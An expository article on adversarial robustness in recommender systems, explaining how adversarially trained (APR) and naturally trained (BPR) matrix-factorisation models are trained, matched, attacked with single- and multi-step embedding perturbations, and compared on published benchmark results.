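# The adversarial robustness gap between adversarially trained and naturally trained recommender models

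## Recommender models, worst-case perturbations and the two ways of training

A recommender system is software that picks the items in a large catalogue that a particular person is likely to want, such as films on Netflix, products on Amazon or videos on YouTube. It learns from records of what people have bought, watched or clicked. Much of this data comes from outsiders, who can tamper with it, for instance by opening fake accounts or doctoring a product photograph. Adversarial robustness is how well a recommender keeps its ranking quality when someone makes the alteration that does the most harm.

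A *naturally trained* model learns from the data as recorded. An *adversarially trained* model also learns from perturbations chosen during training to raise its error. The adversarial robustness gap is the difference in performance between the two under the same attack.

### How matrix factorisation scores an item

Most published work on this gap uses some form of matrix factorisation. In *A survey on Adversarial Recommender Systems*, Deldjoo, Di Noia and Merra (2020) found that this was true of the great majority of the baselines in the studies they reviewed.

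*Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) gives the standard explanation of matrix factorization, a form of collaborative filtering, which relies only on past behaviour. The model represents every user and every item as a list of numbers, called an embedding. In the paper's simplified example, each embedding has two entries, which place a film or viewer on one axis from serious to escapist and another from male-oriented to female-oriented. The model predicts how much a viewer will like a film by taking the dot product of their embeddings, which means multiplying the entries in pairs and adding up the results. For an invented viewer named Gus, the product is high for *Dumb and Dumber*, low for *The Color Purple* and about average for *Braveheart*. In a real model, training finds the axes, typically 20 to 100 of them, and many have no meaning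 that a person could name.

Written out, the score of item i for user u is

ŷᵤᵢ = pᵤ · qᵢ

where pᵤ is the user's embedding and qᵢ the item's. Take a user at (2, −1) and three items: A at (1.5, 0.5), B at (0.5, −1) and C at (−1, 1). The scores are 2.5, 2 and −3, so the list for this user runs A, B, C. A working system does the same for every item the user has not yet interacted with, sorts by score and shows the top of the list. Only the order counts. If every score rises by the same amount, the user sees no difference.

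### The BPR loss

Koren and colleagues fitted embeddings to star ratings by minimising squared error. Many services have no ratings and must work with implicit feedback, meaning clicks, purchases or check-ins. A missing entry in such data may signal dislike, or the person may never have come across the item. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, objected that existing methods for this kind of data did not directly optimise the ranking, and proposed Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR), a loss that compares items in pairs. For a user u, an item i that the user chose and an item j that the user did not choose, the loss is low when i outscores j:

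L(Θ, D) = Σ −ln σ(ŷᵤᵢ − ŷᵤⱼ) + γ‖Θ‖²

The sum runs over all such triples (u, i, j) in the data D. Θ stands for all the embeddings, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the last term, with weight γ, penalises large embeddings so that the model does not fit noise. If i and j have equal scores, the triple contributes 0.69. If i leads by 2, it contributes 0.13, and if i trails by 2, it contributes 2.13. Pairs in the wrong order therefore have the most influence on training.

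*Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation* (He, He and colleagues, 2018) used a dataset from Gowalla, a location-based social network, with about 1.25 million check-ins at 52,400 venues. That makes some 65 billion possible triples, so the training software draws them at random instead of going through them all.

He and colleagues also interpret BPR as a classifier that takes a triple and predicts whether i should rank above j. They expected recommenders to be vulnerable to adversarial examples because of this similarity to image classifiers, where such examples were first discovered.

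### Hit ratio and NDCG

Researchers test a trained model on data withheld from training. He et al. withheld one interaction per user (the latest, where the data had timestamps), trained on the rest, and had the model rank every item absent from each user's training history. The hit ratio HR@k is the share of users whose withheld item ranks in the top k.

Hit ratio ignores where in the top k the item stands. NDCG@k (normalised discounted cumulative gain) takes the position into account:

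NDCG@k = DCG@k / IDCG@k, with DCG@k = Σ relᵣ / log₂(r + 1) over ranks r = 1 to k

Here relᵣ is 1 if the item at rank r is relevant and 0 if not, and IDCG@k is the DCG of a perfect list. With one hidden item per user, IDCG@k is 1, so a user contributes 1/log₂(r + 1) if that item is at rank r within the top k, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose four users have their hidden items at ranks 1, 3, 7 and 40, and k is 10. Three of the four are hits, so HR@10 is 0.75. The NDCG contributions are 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0, which average 0.458. If an attack pushes the first user's item from rank 1 to rank 3 and the second user's from 3 to 7, HR@10 is still 0.75, but NDCG@10 falls to 0.292, a relative drop of 36% that the hit ratio alone would not show.

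Real values are much lower than these. On data from the review site Yelp, the naturally trained model of He and colleagues reached an HR@100 of 0.172 and an NDCG@100 of 0.042. They set k to 100 partly because scores at small k vary a lot when a model ranks the whole catalogue.

### Where a perturbation can enter

An image is a grid of numbers. Adding a little to each number in a picture of a panda leaves a picture of the same panda, although an image classifier may now label it a gibbon. The inputs of a collaborative recommender can't be changed slightly in this way because they are IDs. User 417 is only a name for a row in a table, so there is no user 417.3, and user 418 is a different person. Deldjoo et al. write the perturbed input as "ID + δ", which can simply be the ID of a new user. He et al. add that swapping one user for another in a triple may change which answer is correct, so a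 model that changes its answer has not necessarily made a mistake. Researchers therefore mainly perturb a recommender's embeddings, item content or training data instead.

**Embeddings.** The tester adds a small vector to each user and item embedding in a trained model, so the score becomes (pᵤ + Δᵤ) · (qᵢ + Δᵢ). The perturbation budget ε limits the length of each added vector. In the three-item example above, moving the user from (2, −1) to about (1.84, −1.23) is enough to put B ahead of A. The shift has length 0.28, while the user's original embedding has length 2.24.

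Changing the embeddings directly requires write access to the stored parameters, which hardly anyone outside the company has. An intruder with that access would have no reason to keep to a small ε and could put any item at the top of any list. The embedding attack is therefore best understood as a stress test. He and colleagues assumed that small changes to the parameters of a sound model should not alter its behaviour much, and they took high sensitivity as a sign that the model had overfitted its training data. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Recommender System*, go further and describe parameter perturbation as a way to simulate the effects of malicious attacks. This is partly reasonable, because training on fake accounts does move the embeddings, but it may move them by more than ε or in directions that the stress test doesn't try. Experiments are needed to determine whether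 resistance to embedding perturbations carries over to fake accounts, or the reverse.

**Item content.** Some recommenders compute part of an item's representation from its photograph, title or description. Anyone who supplies that content can change it, including every seller on a marketplace. Pixel values are continuous, so methods from image classification apply almost directly to item images. Text has become more exposed than images as large language models enter recommendation. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, report that recommenders built on such models rely more heavily on item text, and they describe attacks that only insert a sentence such as "This is the most popular choice among customers!" into a product description. A matrix factorisation model that represents items only by their IDs does not have this weakness,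 because it does not use the description.

**Training data.** Without any technical access, an attacker can register accounts and have them click, buy or rate to promote or bury an item. Deldjoo and colleagues describe the usual constraint as a small fraction of fake users, each with a limited number of ratings. From the early 2000s, attackers in the research literature composed these profiles by hand, following simple recipes such as rating random or popular items. Deldjoo and colleagues date the first attack that used machine learning to optimise the profiles to 2016. Wang and colleagues describe a newer variety in which agents built on language models browse and rate like people, which makes the accounts harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues regard attacks that rewrite a genuine user's history as relatively rare in practice. An attack that promotes one item may barely change overall ranking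 quality, so researchers instead count how many genuine users now see that item in their top k (a measure called T-HR@k).

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines *poisoning* as an attack during the training stage and *evasion* as a change to the inputs of a model already in use. Adding fake accounts to the training data is poisoning. Altering a product photograph after training is evasion, but it becomes poisoning if the model later trains on the altered photograph. To test evasion, a researcher trains each model once and then attacks it, whereas testing poisoning requires retraining both models on the corrupted data, because the attack works by changing what they learn.

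Evasion attacks are almost impossible against ID-based matrix factorisation. Zhang and colleagues note that collaborative filtering generally cannot handle new users or items without a model update, so they limit their survey to perturbations of the training phase. The embedding stress test fits neither class well because it is applied after training but does not change any inputs.

### Natural and adversarial training

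Natural training looks for the parameters that make the loss on the recorded data as small as possible:

min_Θ L(Θ, D)

Adversarial training looks for the parameters that make the loss small even after the worst permitted perturbation Δ:

min_Θ max_{‖Δ‖ ≤ ε} L(Θ, D; Δ)

L(Θ, D; Δ) is the loss with Δ applied at the chosen place. For an embedding attack, it is the loss at Θ + Δ. For a content attack, Δ changes the images or texts. For a poisoning attack, Δ adds users to D, so the budget limits the number of accounts rather than the length of Δ. The inner maximisation represents the attacker and the outer minimisation represents the defender. Training alternates between the two. It finds a harmful perturbation for the current parameters, adjusts the parameters to lower the loss under it, and then searches again, because the old perturbation may no longer be the worst one.

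Practical versions usually add a weighted worst-case loss to the ordinary loss, since a model that does well only under attack would be of little use. Adversarial Personalized Ranking (APR), the method of He and colleagues, does this with BPR for both terms. Some methods called adversarial training don't follow the formula. Zhang and colleagues also use the name for a method that adds invented users chosen to *lower* the loss, to counteract malicious accounts already in the data.

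The maximum in the formula is also somewhat idealised. Even for plain matrix factorisation, He and colleagues could not compute the worst perturbation exactly, so they approximated it with one step along the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. "Worst case" in this literature therefore means the worst perturbation that a particular search found. Deldjoo and colleagues likewise say that the robustness gained from adversarial training depends on the type of attack used in training.

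A comparison of the two models holds the architecture, the data and the attack fixed and changes only the training. It measures only how much training against simulated perturbations improves the rankings under attack, if at all. The safety of a given shop or video site also depends on many other things, including how easily its operators spot fake accounts.

Such a comparison still needs a baseline, because any model gets worse if perturbed enough. Random noise of the same size provides one. To see how its effect differs from that of a worst-case perturbation, let d = qᵢ − qⱼ be the difference between the embeddings of items i and j. Shifting the user's embedding by Δ changes the lead of i over j by Δ · d. The most harmful shift of length ε points directly against d and cuts the lead by ε‖d‖. A random shift of the same length is as likely to raise the lead as to lower it, and typically changes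 it by only ε‖d‖/√K, where K is the number of entries in the embedding. With K = 64, the size He and colleagues used, that is an eighth of the worst case.

This calculation covers one user and one pair of items. A user's embedding is used in thousands of pairs, and the item embeddings move too, so the real ratio has to be measured. On Gowalla, at ε = 0.4, He and colleagues found that random noise reduced the naturally trained model's NDCG by 1.6%, while adversarial noise reduced it by 21.2%. If the two figures had been close, the result would have suggested that the model was unstable in general or that the search had failed to find anything more damaging than random noise.

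## Training a comparable pair of models

The adversarially trained model in the pair usually comes from APR or a method derived from it. In APR, He and colleagues first fit a matrix factorisation model with BPR until it has mostly converged, then add the worst-case term. They reason that ordinary training is enough while a model still underfits, and that perturbations become useful once it starts to overfit. This procedure also suits the measurement, because both models in the pair can start from the same BPR model.

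### One APR update

APR minimises the sum of two BPR losses:

L_APR(Θ) = L(Θ, D) + λ L(Θ + Δ, D)

Δ is the worst-case perturbation within the budget ε, and λ is the weight of the perturbed loss. Each update runs as follows.

1. Draw a triple (u, i, j) at random, as in BPR.
2. Compute the lead m = ŷᵤᵢ − ŷᵤⱼ and the gradient of the loss −ln σ(m) for each of the three embeddings. The gradient is −(1 − σ(m))(qᵢ − qⱼ) for the user, −(1 − σ(m))pᵤ for the chosen item and +(1 − σ(m))pᵤ for the other item.
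3. Scale each gradient to length ε. This gives Δᵤ = −ε(qᵢ − qⱼ)/‖qᵢ − qⱼ‖, Δᵢ = −εpᵤ/‖pᵤ‖ and Δⱼ = +εpᵤ/‖pᵤ‖.
4. Add these to the embeddings and compute the lead again: m′ = (pᵤ + Δᵤ) · (qᵢ + Δᵢ − qⱼ − Δⱼ).
5. Holding Δ fixed, move the original embeddings a small step down the gradient of −ln σ(m) − λ ln σ(m′) + γ‖Θ‖². The learning rate η sets the size of the step.

The perturbations are temporary, and each update computes new ones. The weight λ affects only the last step, because scaling the gradient to length ε cancels any constant in front of it.

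Because the budget applies to each embedding separately, the total change to the model is far larger than ε. Gowalla has over 106,000 users and venues combined, so an attack that moves each of their vectors by 0.5 moves the model as a whole by about 163.

He and colleagues process 512 triples at a time. An item can be chosen in one triple and unchosen in another, so they add up each vector's gradients across the batch before scaling. Triples that the model gets wrong then influence the direction of the perturbation most.

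### A worked triple

Let the user be at (1, 0), the chosen item at (1, 0) and the other item at (0.4, 0.8), with ε = 0.25. The scores are 1 and 0.4, so the chosen item leads by 0.6 and the loss is 0.44. The difference between the two items, (0.6, −0.8), has length 1.

| | Embedding | Perturbation | Perturbed embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | (1, 0) | (−0.15, 0.2) | (0.85, 0.2) |
| Chosen item | (1, 0) | (−0.25, 0) | (0.75, 0) |
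| Other item | (0.4, 0.8) | (0.25, 0) | (0.65, 0.8) |

The scores are now 0.6375 and 0.7125. The lead has fallen from 0.6 to −0.075, so the order has flipped, and the loss has risen to 0.73. This perturbation is slightly weaker than the worst case, because the gradient measures the effect of moving each of the three vectors while the other two stay fixed. A search over all directions lowers the lead to about −0.12.

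An APR update with η = 0.1, λ = 1 and no L2 penalty raises the chosen item's lead to 0.83, or 0.14 under a new attack of the same size. An ordinary BPR update from the same starting point gives a lead of 0.71, or 0.02 under attack. Most of the difference comes from APR's longer step, which results from adding a second loss of similar size. A BPR update at twice the learning rate gives a lead of 0.82, or 0.11 under attack.

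The two methods differ more once the model has learned to rank most pairs correctly. The factor 1 − σ(m) scales how much a triple changes the embeddings. At a lead of m = 3 it is only 0.05, so the triple has little effect under BPR. If an attack could cut that lead to 1, the factor in APR's perturbed loss would still be 0.27. APR therefore continues to adjust the embeddings for correctly ordered pairs if an attack could substantially reduce their lead.

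### Choosing ε and λ

He and colleagues tried values of ε from 0.001 to 5 and of λ from 0.001 to 1,000, and settled on ε = 0.5 and λ = 1 for all three of their datasets. The choice of ε matters much more than the choice of λ. Below about 0.1, APR behaved much like BPR. Above 1, ranking quality fell sharply even without an attack, which they attributed to perturbations large enough to disrupt learning. Raising λ towards 1 gradually improved results, and raising it further made little difference.

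Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free*, varied the weight λ again on four datasets, with ε fixed at 0.5 and embeddings of 128 entries. Quality rose until λ reached about 100 and then levelled off. They also dropped the clean loss altogether, which is the limit of an infinitely large λ. This gave slightly better results on three datasets and slightly worse results on Yelp, but the differences were not statistically significant. Once λ is large enough, the clean loss adds little, so a researcher can devote most of the tuning to ε.

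Both teams judged these settings by ranking quality on unperturbed data. The ε that gives the best rankings on that data may not give the most protection, so a study of the gap should state whether it tuned ε for ranking quality or for protection.

### Matching the two models

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained a model with BPR for 1,000 epochs, where an epoch is as many random draws as there are interactions in the training data. They then continued training one copy with BPR and another with APR, and tested both every 20 epochs. The BPR copy needs the extra epochs because otherwise any effect of longer training would be attributed to APR. On data from the image-sharing site Pinterest, for example, the BPR copy's hit ratio started to fall after epoch 1,000 while its NDCG kept rising.

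Several other things have to match:

- **Architecture.** Both models need the same scoring function and embedding size. He and colleagues found that APR improved ranking quality less when embeddings were small, which they explained by the smaller model's limited capacity to overfit. A result at one size may therefore not hold at another.
- **Data.** Both need the same training, validation and test interactions, prepared in the same way. Using the same random seed for drawing triples removes another source of difference.
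- **Optimiser.** He and colleagues used Adagrad, which shrinks the step for each parameter as its past gradients accumulate. Resetting that record for one copy and not the other would give the first copy larger steps. The learning rate also needs separate tuning for each model, because the worked triple shows how easily a longer step can pass for a benefit of adversarial training.
- **Stopping and tuning.** Both models should stop by the same rule and get the same number of trial runs. APR has two more settings than BPR, and a method that gets more attempts will have a better best attempt, partly by luck. He and colleagues chose settings by NDCG@100 on one further interaction withheld from each user. Their use of a single ε and λ for every dataset limits the advantage that APR could gain from extra tuning.
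- **Other defences.** Zhang and colleagues treat the detection of fraudulent accounts as a separate family of defences. If only the adversarially trained model also has such a filter, the comparison can't tell the two effects apart.

Training for the same number of epochs takes more computing time with APR than with BPR. When Chen and colleagues timed matrix factorisation on Nvidia V100 graphics processors, an APR epoch took 1.8 to 1.9 times as long as a BPR epoch. On their largest dataset, Amazon-Book, another 1,000 epochs at the measured speeds would take about 36 hours with BPR and 64 hours with APR. A researcher who wants to match computing time would have to train the BPR copy for almost twice as many epochs. The extra epochs would probably change its accuracy very little, since both teams saw only small gains from continuing with BPR. Their training curves do not show whether longer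 training would make it more or less vulnerable, so an equal-time run is worth including at least once.

The shared starting model must also have converged before the two training runs branch. If BPR is still improving quickly at that point, the result also depends on which method finishes ordinary learning faster. He et al. branched after 1,000 epochs and Chen et al. after 200, but the number of epochs matters less than whether performance has leveled off.

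### Two control models

Training two more models from the same checkpoint helps explain why the APR model resists the attack better, which comparing even a well-matched pair does not establish.

One control is a BPR model with carefully tuned L2 regularisation, the γ‖Θ‖² term of the BPR loss. L2 is the usual remedy for overfitting, which He and colleagues blame for BPR's vulnerability. If this control resists the attack as well as APR does, worst-case perturbations are unnecessary, and L2 regularisation, which takes less compute, is enough. He and colleagues tuned the L2 weight of their BPR baseline, so the published comparison already covers part of this, but they tuned it for ranking quality. A stricter control would also include the L2 weight that gives the best score under attack. L2 also shortens the embeddings while APR lengthens them, which changes how much damage a perturbation of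 fixed length can do.

The other control trains on random noise. It follows the APR procedure, including the second loss and its weight λ, except that step 3 draws a random direction for each vector and scales it to length ε. If the noise-trained model matches APR, the search for harmful directions adds nothing, and the benefit comes either from perturbing the embeddings in any direction or from the longer steps that a second loss produces. In the worked triple, random shifts leave the lead at 0.6 on average, so the order rarely flips under this control.

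He and colleagues attacked their BPR model with random noise but did not train a model on it, so their results do not exclude this explanation. Two papers on other kinds of model suggest that APR would outperform the noise control. *Self-Progressing Robust Training* (2020) calls the robustness gained from Gaussian noise (random noise drawn from a bell curve) marginal compared with adversarial training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes random noise as effective in practice but reports larger gains from optimising the distribution of the perturbations. The control still has to be run, because in recommenders the perturbation is added to the learned embeddings instead of an image.

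### SharpCF: a cheaper substitute for the attack

APR is slow because it computes one gradient to find the perturbation and another to update the model. SharpCF, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, leaves out the perturbation. Their argument starts from APR without the clean loss, which they split into two parts:

max L(Θ + Δ) = L(Θ) + [max L(Θ + Δ) − L(Θ)]

The bracketed term is the sharpness of the loss, the most it can rise within a distance ε of the current embeddings. For small ε, this is roughly ε times the length of the gradient. In the worked triple, each of the three vectors has its own limit, so the estimate is ε times the sum of the three gradient lengths, or 0.27. The actual rise was 0.29.

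Reducing the length of the gradient directly would require expensive second derivatives. Chen and colleagues instead penalise fast changes in the model's scores:

L_SharpCF = L_BPR + (μ/|B|) Σ (ŷᵤᵢ now − ŷᵤᵢ three epochs earlier)²

The sum runs over the user–item pairs in the batch B that come from recorded interactions, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. Storing the scores takes little extra memory. For Amazon-Book, which has just under 3 million interactions, three epochs of scores come to about 9 million numbers.

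The step from sharpness to this penalty is heuristic. Taken literally, the derivation minimises the loss at the start of training minus the current loss, so raising the current loss would lower the objective. Chen and colleagues avoid this by squaring the difference. The squared penalty slows learning and may lead to flatter regions, but it does not estimate the worst case.

| Seconds per epoch (Chen and colleagues) | BPR | APR | SharpCF |
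|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 16.5 | 30.5 | 17.1 |
| Gowalla | 28.3 | 50.1 | 28.7 |
| Yelp2018 | 45.8 | 88.6 | 46.1 |
| Amazon-Book | 127.8 | 230.1 | 128.9 |

Training SharpCF takes at most 4% more computation than training BPR. SharpCF also ranked items better on unperturbed data. On Amazon-Book, NDCG@10 averaged over five runs was 0.0223 for BPR, 0.0259 for APR and 0.0294 for SharpCF. But Chen and colleagues did not attack any of the models. Their evidence on robustness is a set of plots showing that the loss rises more slowly for APR and SharpCF than for BPR as the parameters move along a random direction, and the noise test on Gowalla showed that random directions are a poor guide to worst-case ones. SharpCF belongs in a comparison as a third model alongside BPR and APR. It can't replace APR because it never trains on a perturbation.

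### Variants that change the perturbation

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Directional Adversarial Training for Recommender Systems*, object to the direction that APR chooses. Moving a user's embedding wherever the loss rises fastest may put it among users with quite different tastes, or in a region with no users. Their method instead picks one of the user's 20 nearest neighbours at random and moves the user along the line to that neighbour. It moves the chosen item along the line to another item from the user's history, and the unchosen item along the line to another item the user has not chosen. Only the distance along each line is optimised, and for a single triple their formula reduces this to a choice of sign, a full ε towards the neighbour or a full ε away.

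This makes the perturbation more realistic but the attack much weaker. The model is trained against only a few of the directions that a gradient attack can use. Xu and colleagues measured ranking quality without any attack, so how well the model resists the other directions is unknown. They used generalised matrix factorisation, which puts a small neural network on top of the embeddings, and trained it normally for 120 epochs before 80 epochs of directional training. On Ciao, a product review site, NDCG@10 was 0.201 with ordinary training, 0.214 with APR and 0.230 with the directional method. These values are not comparable with those of He and colleagues, because each test item was ranked against only 499 others instead of the whole catalogue.

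One variant comes close to the random-noise control. It picks target users and items from the whole dataset, regardless of similarity, but still optimises the distance. It scored 0.198 on Ciao, below ordinary training, and 0.182 on the film-rating dataset MovieLens, almost level with ordinary training. Arbitrary perturbations therefore did not reproduce APR's accuracy gain, which is mild evidence that the direction matters. Whether direction also matters for resistance to attack is untested.

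CascadeAT applies adversarial training to sequential recommenders, which predict a user's next item from the order of earlier ones. Tan, Heinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust and Accurate Sequential Recommendation with Cascade-guided Adversarial Training*, observe that training uses some interactions in a sequence much more often than others, and that the less used ones can be more vulnerable. They add one perturbation to the embeddings of the items in the user's history. They add another to the user embedding that the model computes from that history, and to the embeddings of the items it has to score. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus one adversarial loss for each of these two levels. The ordinary loss is binary cross-entropy, which judges each user–item pair separately instead of comparing two items. The naturally trained partner must therefore be the same sequential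 model with the same loss, not a BPR matrix factorisation model, which would differ in both respects.

CascadeAT's perturbation budget is also hard to compare with APR's. *DrEM* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on video recommendation, notes that CascadeAT scales the perturbation with an interaction's position in the sequence, and that another method, VAT, adapts it to each user's vulnerability. Neither method has a single ε to compare with APR's 0.5. A fair test would match the average size of the training perturbations, or tune each method separately, and then attack all the models with the same budget.

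*Robust Recommendation with Adversarial Gaussian Data Augmentation* (Wang and Chen, 2023) introduced GaussAug. As Huang and colleagues describe it, the method draws Gaussian perturbations, some centred on the embedding and some guided by the gradient, and trains on the one with the highest loss. This places it between the noise control and APR. How close it comes to APR depends heavily on the gradient guidance, because sampling without it is inefficient in many dimensions. For one user and one pair of items, with 64-dimensional embeddings, the most harmful of ten random directions typically has only about a fifth of the effect of the worst possible direction.

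Huang and colleagues tested GaussAug at the video platform Kuaishou, where one model predicts how likely a viewer is to take actions such as clicking, liking or commenting, and a second model combines these predictions into a ranking. They added Gaussian noise to the predictions and measured how well the second model kept the original order, for seven kinds of behaviour and two ranking models. GaussAug beat the unmodified model in 9 of the 14 comparisons and lost in 5. LSPR, a method that trains on Gaussian noise without searching for the worst sample, won all 14, although Huang and colleagues describe the gains of both methods as inconsistent. The differences were tiny, at most about 0.003 on a scale where 0.5 is a random order and 1 a perfect one, and were reported without error bars. The tests also used random noise, which is what LSPR trains on. A worst-case attack on the same models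 could well put GaussAug ahead of LSPR, and a comparison that includes both the noise-trained control and such an attack would test this.

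## Attacking the embeddings and computing the gap

After training, the tester freezes both models, perturbs the embeddings of each and ranks the catalogue again. Each model needs its own perturbation, computed from its own gradients, because a shift that damages one model may do little to the other. The tester then computes the gap from each model's scores before and after the attack.

### The single-step attack

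He and colleagues attack a trained model as follows.

1. Pair every interaction in the training data with one randomly drawn item that the user has not chosen. On Gowalla this gives about 1.2 million triples instead of 65 billion.
2. Add up the gradients of the BPR loss over these triples, separately for each user and item embedding.
3. Scale each summed gradient to length ε and add it to the embedding.
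4. Rank all items for every user with the perturbed embeddings, and compute NDCG on the withheld interactions.

This is APR's perturbation step applied once to the whole model instead of batch by batch. The withheld interactions are not used until step 4.

Later papers call the method FGSM ("fast gradient sign method"), after an attack on image classifiers. The image version uses only the sign of each entry in the gradient, whereas the recommender version scales the whole gradient to a fixed length, preserving its direction.

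On Gowalla at ε = 1, the attack lowered NDCG by 55.4% but pairwise accuracy, the share of training pairs in the right order, by only 5.1%, so a tester who checked only pairwise accuracy would badly underestimate the damage. The size of the catalogue probably explains much of the difference. Among 52,400 venues, a loss of five percentage points in pairwise accuracy puts about 2,600 more venues ahead of the average chosen one, and the scored list has only 100 places.

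On Gowalla at ε = 0.4, adversarial noise did 13 times as much damage as random noise. That exceeds the factor of eight calculated earlier for one user and one pair, perhaps because random shifts improve some pairs and harm others, so their effects partly cancel over a whole list. The factor also depends on ε. *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings* (Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues, 2020) gives He and colleagues' figures for ε = 1 as about 10% for random noise and 55% for adversarial noise, a factor of five or six. A test therefore needs a new random baseline at each ε.

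The damage also depends on which parameters are perturbed. Yuan, Yao and Benatallah (2018), in *Adversarial Collaborative Auto-encoder for Top-N Recommendation*, attacked a naturally trained auto-encoder, a neural network that compresses a user's history into a short vector and predicts preferences from it. Its HR@5 on MovieLens was 0.571 before the attack. Adversarial noise reduced this to 0.320 when added to the decoder weights, which turn the short vector into item scores, and to 0.514 when added to the encoder weights, which do the compressing. Gaussian noise on either set of weights left it at 0.569 or above.

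The network also has a separate embedding for each user, and neither kind of noise had much effect when added to it. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the embedding being only an auxiliary input with far fewer entries than the weights. A tester who perturbed only the user embeddings would have wrongly concluded that the network was robust. The decoder weights are the closest counterpart to the item embeddings of matrix factorisation, because they contain one vector per item.

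### Results under a single step

He et al. attacked both models at three budgets. They had trained the APR model with ε = 0.5, so the two larger budgets exceed the one used in training.

| Relative drop in NDCG | ε | Naturally trained (BPR) | Adversarially trained (APR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.5 | 22.1% | 4.7% |
| Yelp | 1 | 42.7% | 12.5% |
| Yelp | 2 | 63.8% | 31.0% |
| Pinterest | 0.5 | 9.5% | 2.6% |
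| Pinterest | 1 | 25.1% | 7.2% |
| Pinterest | 2 | 55.7% | 23.4% |
| Gowalla | 0.5 | 26.3% | 2.9% |
| Gowalla | 1 | 53.0% | 13.2% |
| Gowalla | 2 | 78.0% | 29.2% |

The naturally trained model lost more in all nine comparisons. Even at four times the training budget, APR lost less than a third of its NDCG on every dataset, while BPR lost more than half.

The paper gives no error bars, but it reports two of the attacks on BPR twice, which gives a rough idea of the variation. In the opening experiment, the drops were 55.4% on Gowalla at ε = 1 and 57.8% on Pinterest at ε = 2, each about two points higher than in the table. He and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, which could come from different random pairs or a different training checkpoint. The smallest difference between the two models is 6.9 points, so variation of this size would not change the overall result.

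A more serious limitation is that the test used the same single-step method as APR's training, so it does not measure the model's robustness to stronger attacks.

### The multi-step attack

Anelli and colleagues adapted two stronger attacks from image classification, the basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD). Both build the perturbation gradually.

1. Start from the trained embeddings (BIM), or from embeddings with a small random shift drawn from a uniform distribution (PGD).
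2. Compute the gradient of the BPR loss at the current, already perturbed embeddings.
3. Move a short step of size α along it.
4. Clip the result, so that no entry of any embedding differs from its original value by more than ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for L iterations, then rank all items and compute the score.

The gain comes from recomputing the gradient. In the worked triple, a single step brought the chosen item's lead down to −0.075. If the attacker recomputes the three directions at the perturbed position and applies them at full length to the original vectors, the lead falls to −0.117, which is very close to the minimum. Recomputing can improve the attack more on a whole model, because pairs with a large lead barely affect the first gradient, due to the factor 1 − σ(m), but count for more as their lead shrinks.

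Step 4 limits each entry of the vector but not the vector's length, so the same ε may allow this attack a larger perturbation than the single-step one. It also takes more computing time. In *MSAP*, the 2021 conference version of the study, Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues put the computing time for L iterations at L times that of a single step.

### LastFM and MovieLens under both attacks

Anelli and colleagues used two datasets of about a million interactions each. LastFM has listening records for 2,847 people and 33,164 items, and MovieLens-1M has 6,040 people's ratings of 3,706 films. They followed He and colleagues' training scheme. All attacks used ε = 0.5, and the multi-step attacks used α = ε/4. They scored the top 10 instead of the top 100, and trained the BPR model without L2 regularisation, so the comparison lacks a well-regularised natural model.

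| nDCG@10 | No attack | Single-step | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM, BPR | 0.2033 | 0.1216 | 0.0111 | 0.0100 |
| LastFM, APR | 0.2421 | 0.2147 | 0.1010 | 0.1030 |
| MovieLens-1M, BPR | 0.0447 | 0.0368 | 0.0174 | 0.0172 |
| MovieLens-1M, APR | 0.0462 | 0.0419 | 0.0228 | 0.0231 |

On LastFM, the unperturbed BPR model placed the withheld item in the top 10 for 31% of users, and PGD reduced this to about 2%. For APR, the share fell from 36% to 17%, so it lost over half of its quality but kept much more than BPR did. On MovieLens, the two models ended up much closer together.

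BIM and PGD did almost equal damage. In image classification, PGD's random start makes it the stronger of the two. Anelli and colleagues suggest that the random start matters less here because BPR computes its gradients from differences between pairs.

The BIM and PGD columns are averages over all iterations of the attack, including early ones that had done little damage, so they understate what a finished attack can do. On LastFM, PGD had reduced BPR to 0.0080 by iteration 25 and to 0.0051 by iteration 50. APR scored 0.1448 after 20 iterations, 0.1154 after 30 and 0.1106 after 50. Since APR's average over the whole run is only 0.1030, its score must have fallen further after iteration 50. A tester should run the attack on each model until the score stops falling, and report that score.

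Anelli and colleagues also plotted a random recommender as a floor, and wrote that BPR started to perform similarly to it after about 25 iterations. BPR's printed scores are well above random, though the two may look alike on the scale of the plot. A recommender that picks 10 of 33,164 items at random has an expected nDCG@10 of about 0.00014. BPR's 0.0080 is nearly 60 times that, and its 0.0051 at iteration 50 is still 37 times as high. The attack destroyed most, but not all, of the model's useful information about users.

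A list of the most popular items is a stricter baseline, because any service could show one without a model. He and colleagues report that such a list has an NDCG@100 of 0.017 on Yelp and 0.043 on Gowalla. Applying the relative drops they report at ε = 2 to BPR's unperturbed scores gives 0.015 and 0.041, both slightly below the popularity list. APR would still score 0.032 and 0.157.

### Sparse and dense data

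To find out which datasets are most vulnerable, Anelli and colleagues made ten smaller versions of each by removing users and items with fewer than k interactions, for k from 10 to 100. Density, the share of all possible user–item pairs with a recorded interaction, rises with k. On MovieLens, PGD lowered BPR's nDCG by 43.8% at a density of 0.051 and by 28.9% at 0.139. They attribute the smaller drop to stronger interdependence among users and items in dense data.

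Density hardly mattered for APR. The line fitted to the PGD results has a slope of −96.10 for BPR and −3.65 for APR, so one more percentage point of density reduces the drop by about 1 point for BPR and 0.04 points for APR. The difference between the two models therefore shrinks as data become denser, mainly because the naturally trained BPR becomes less fragile.

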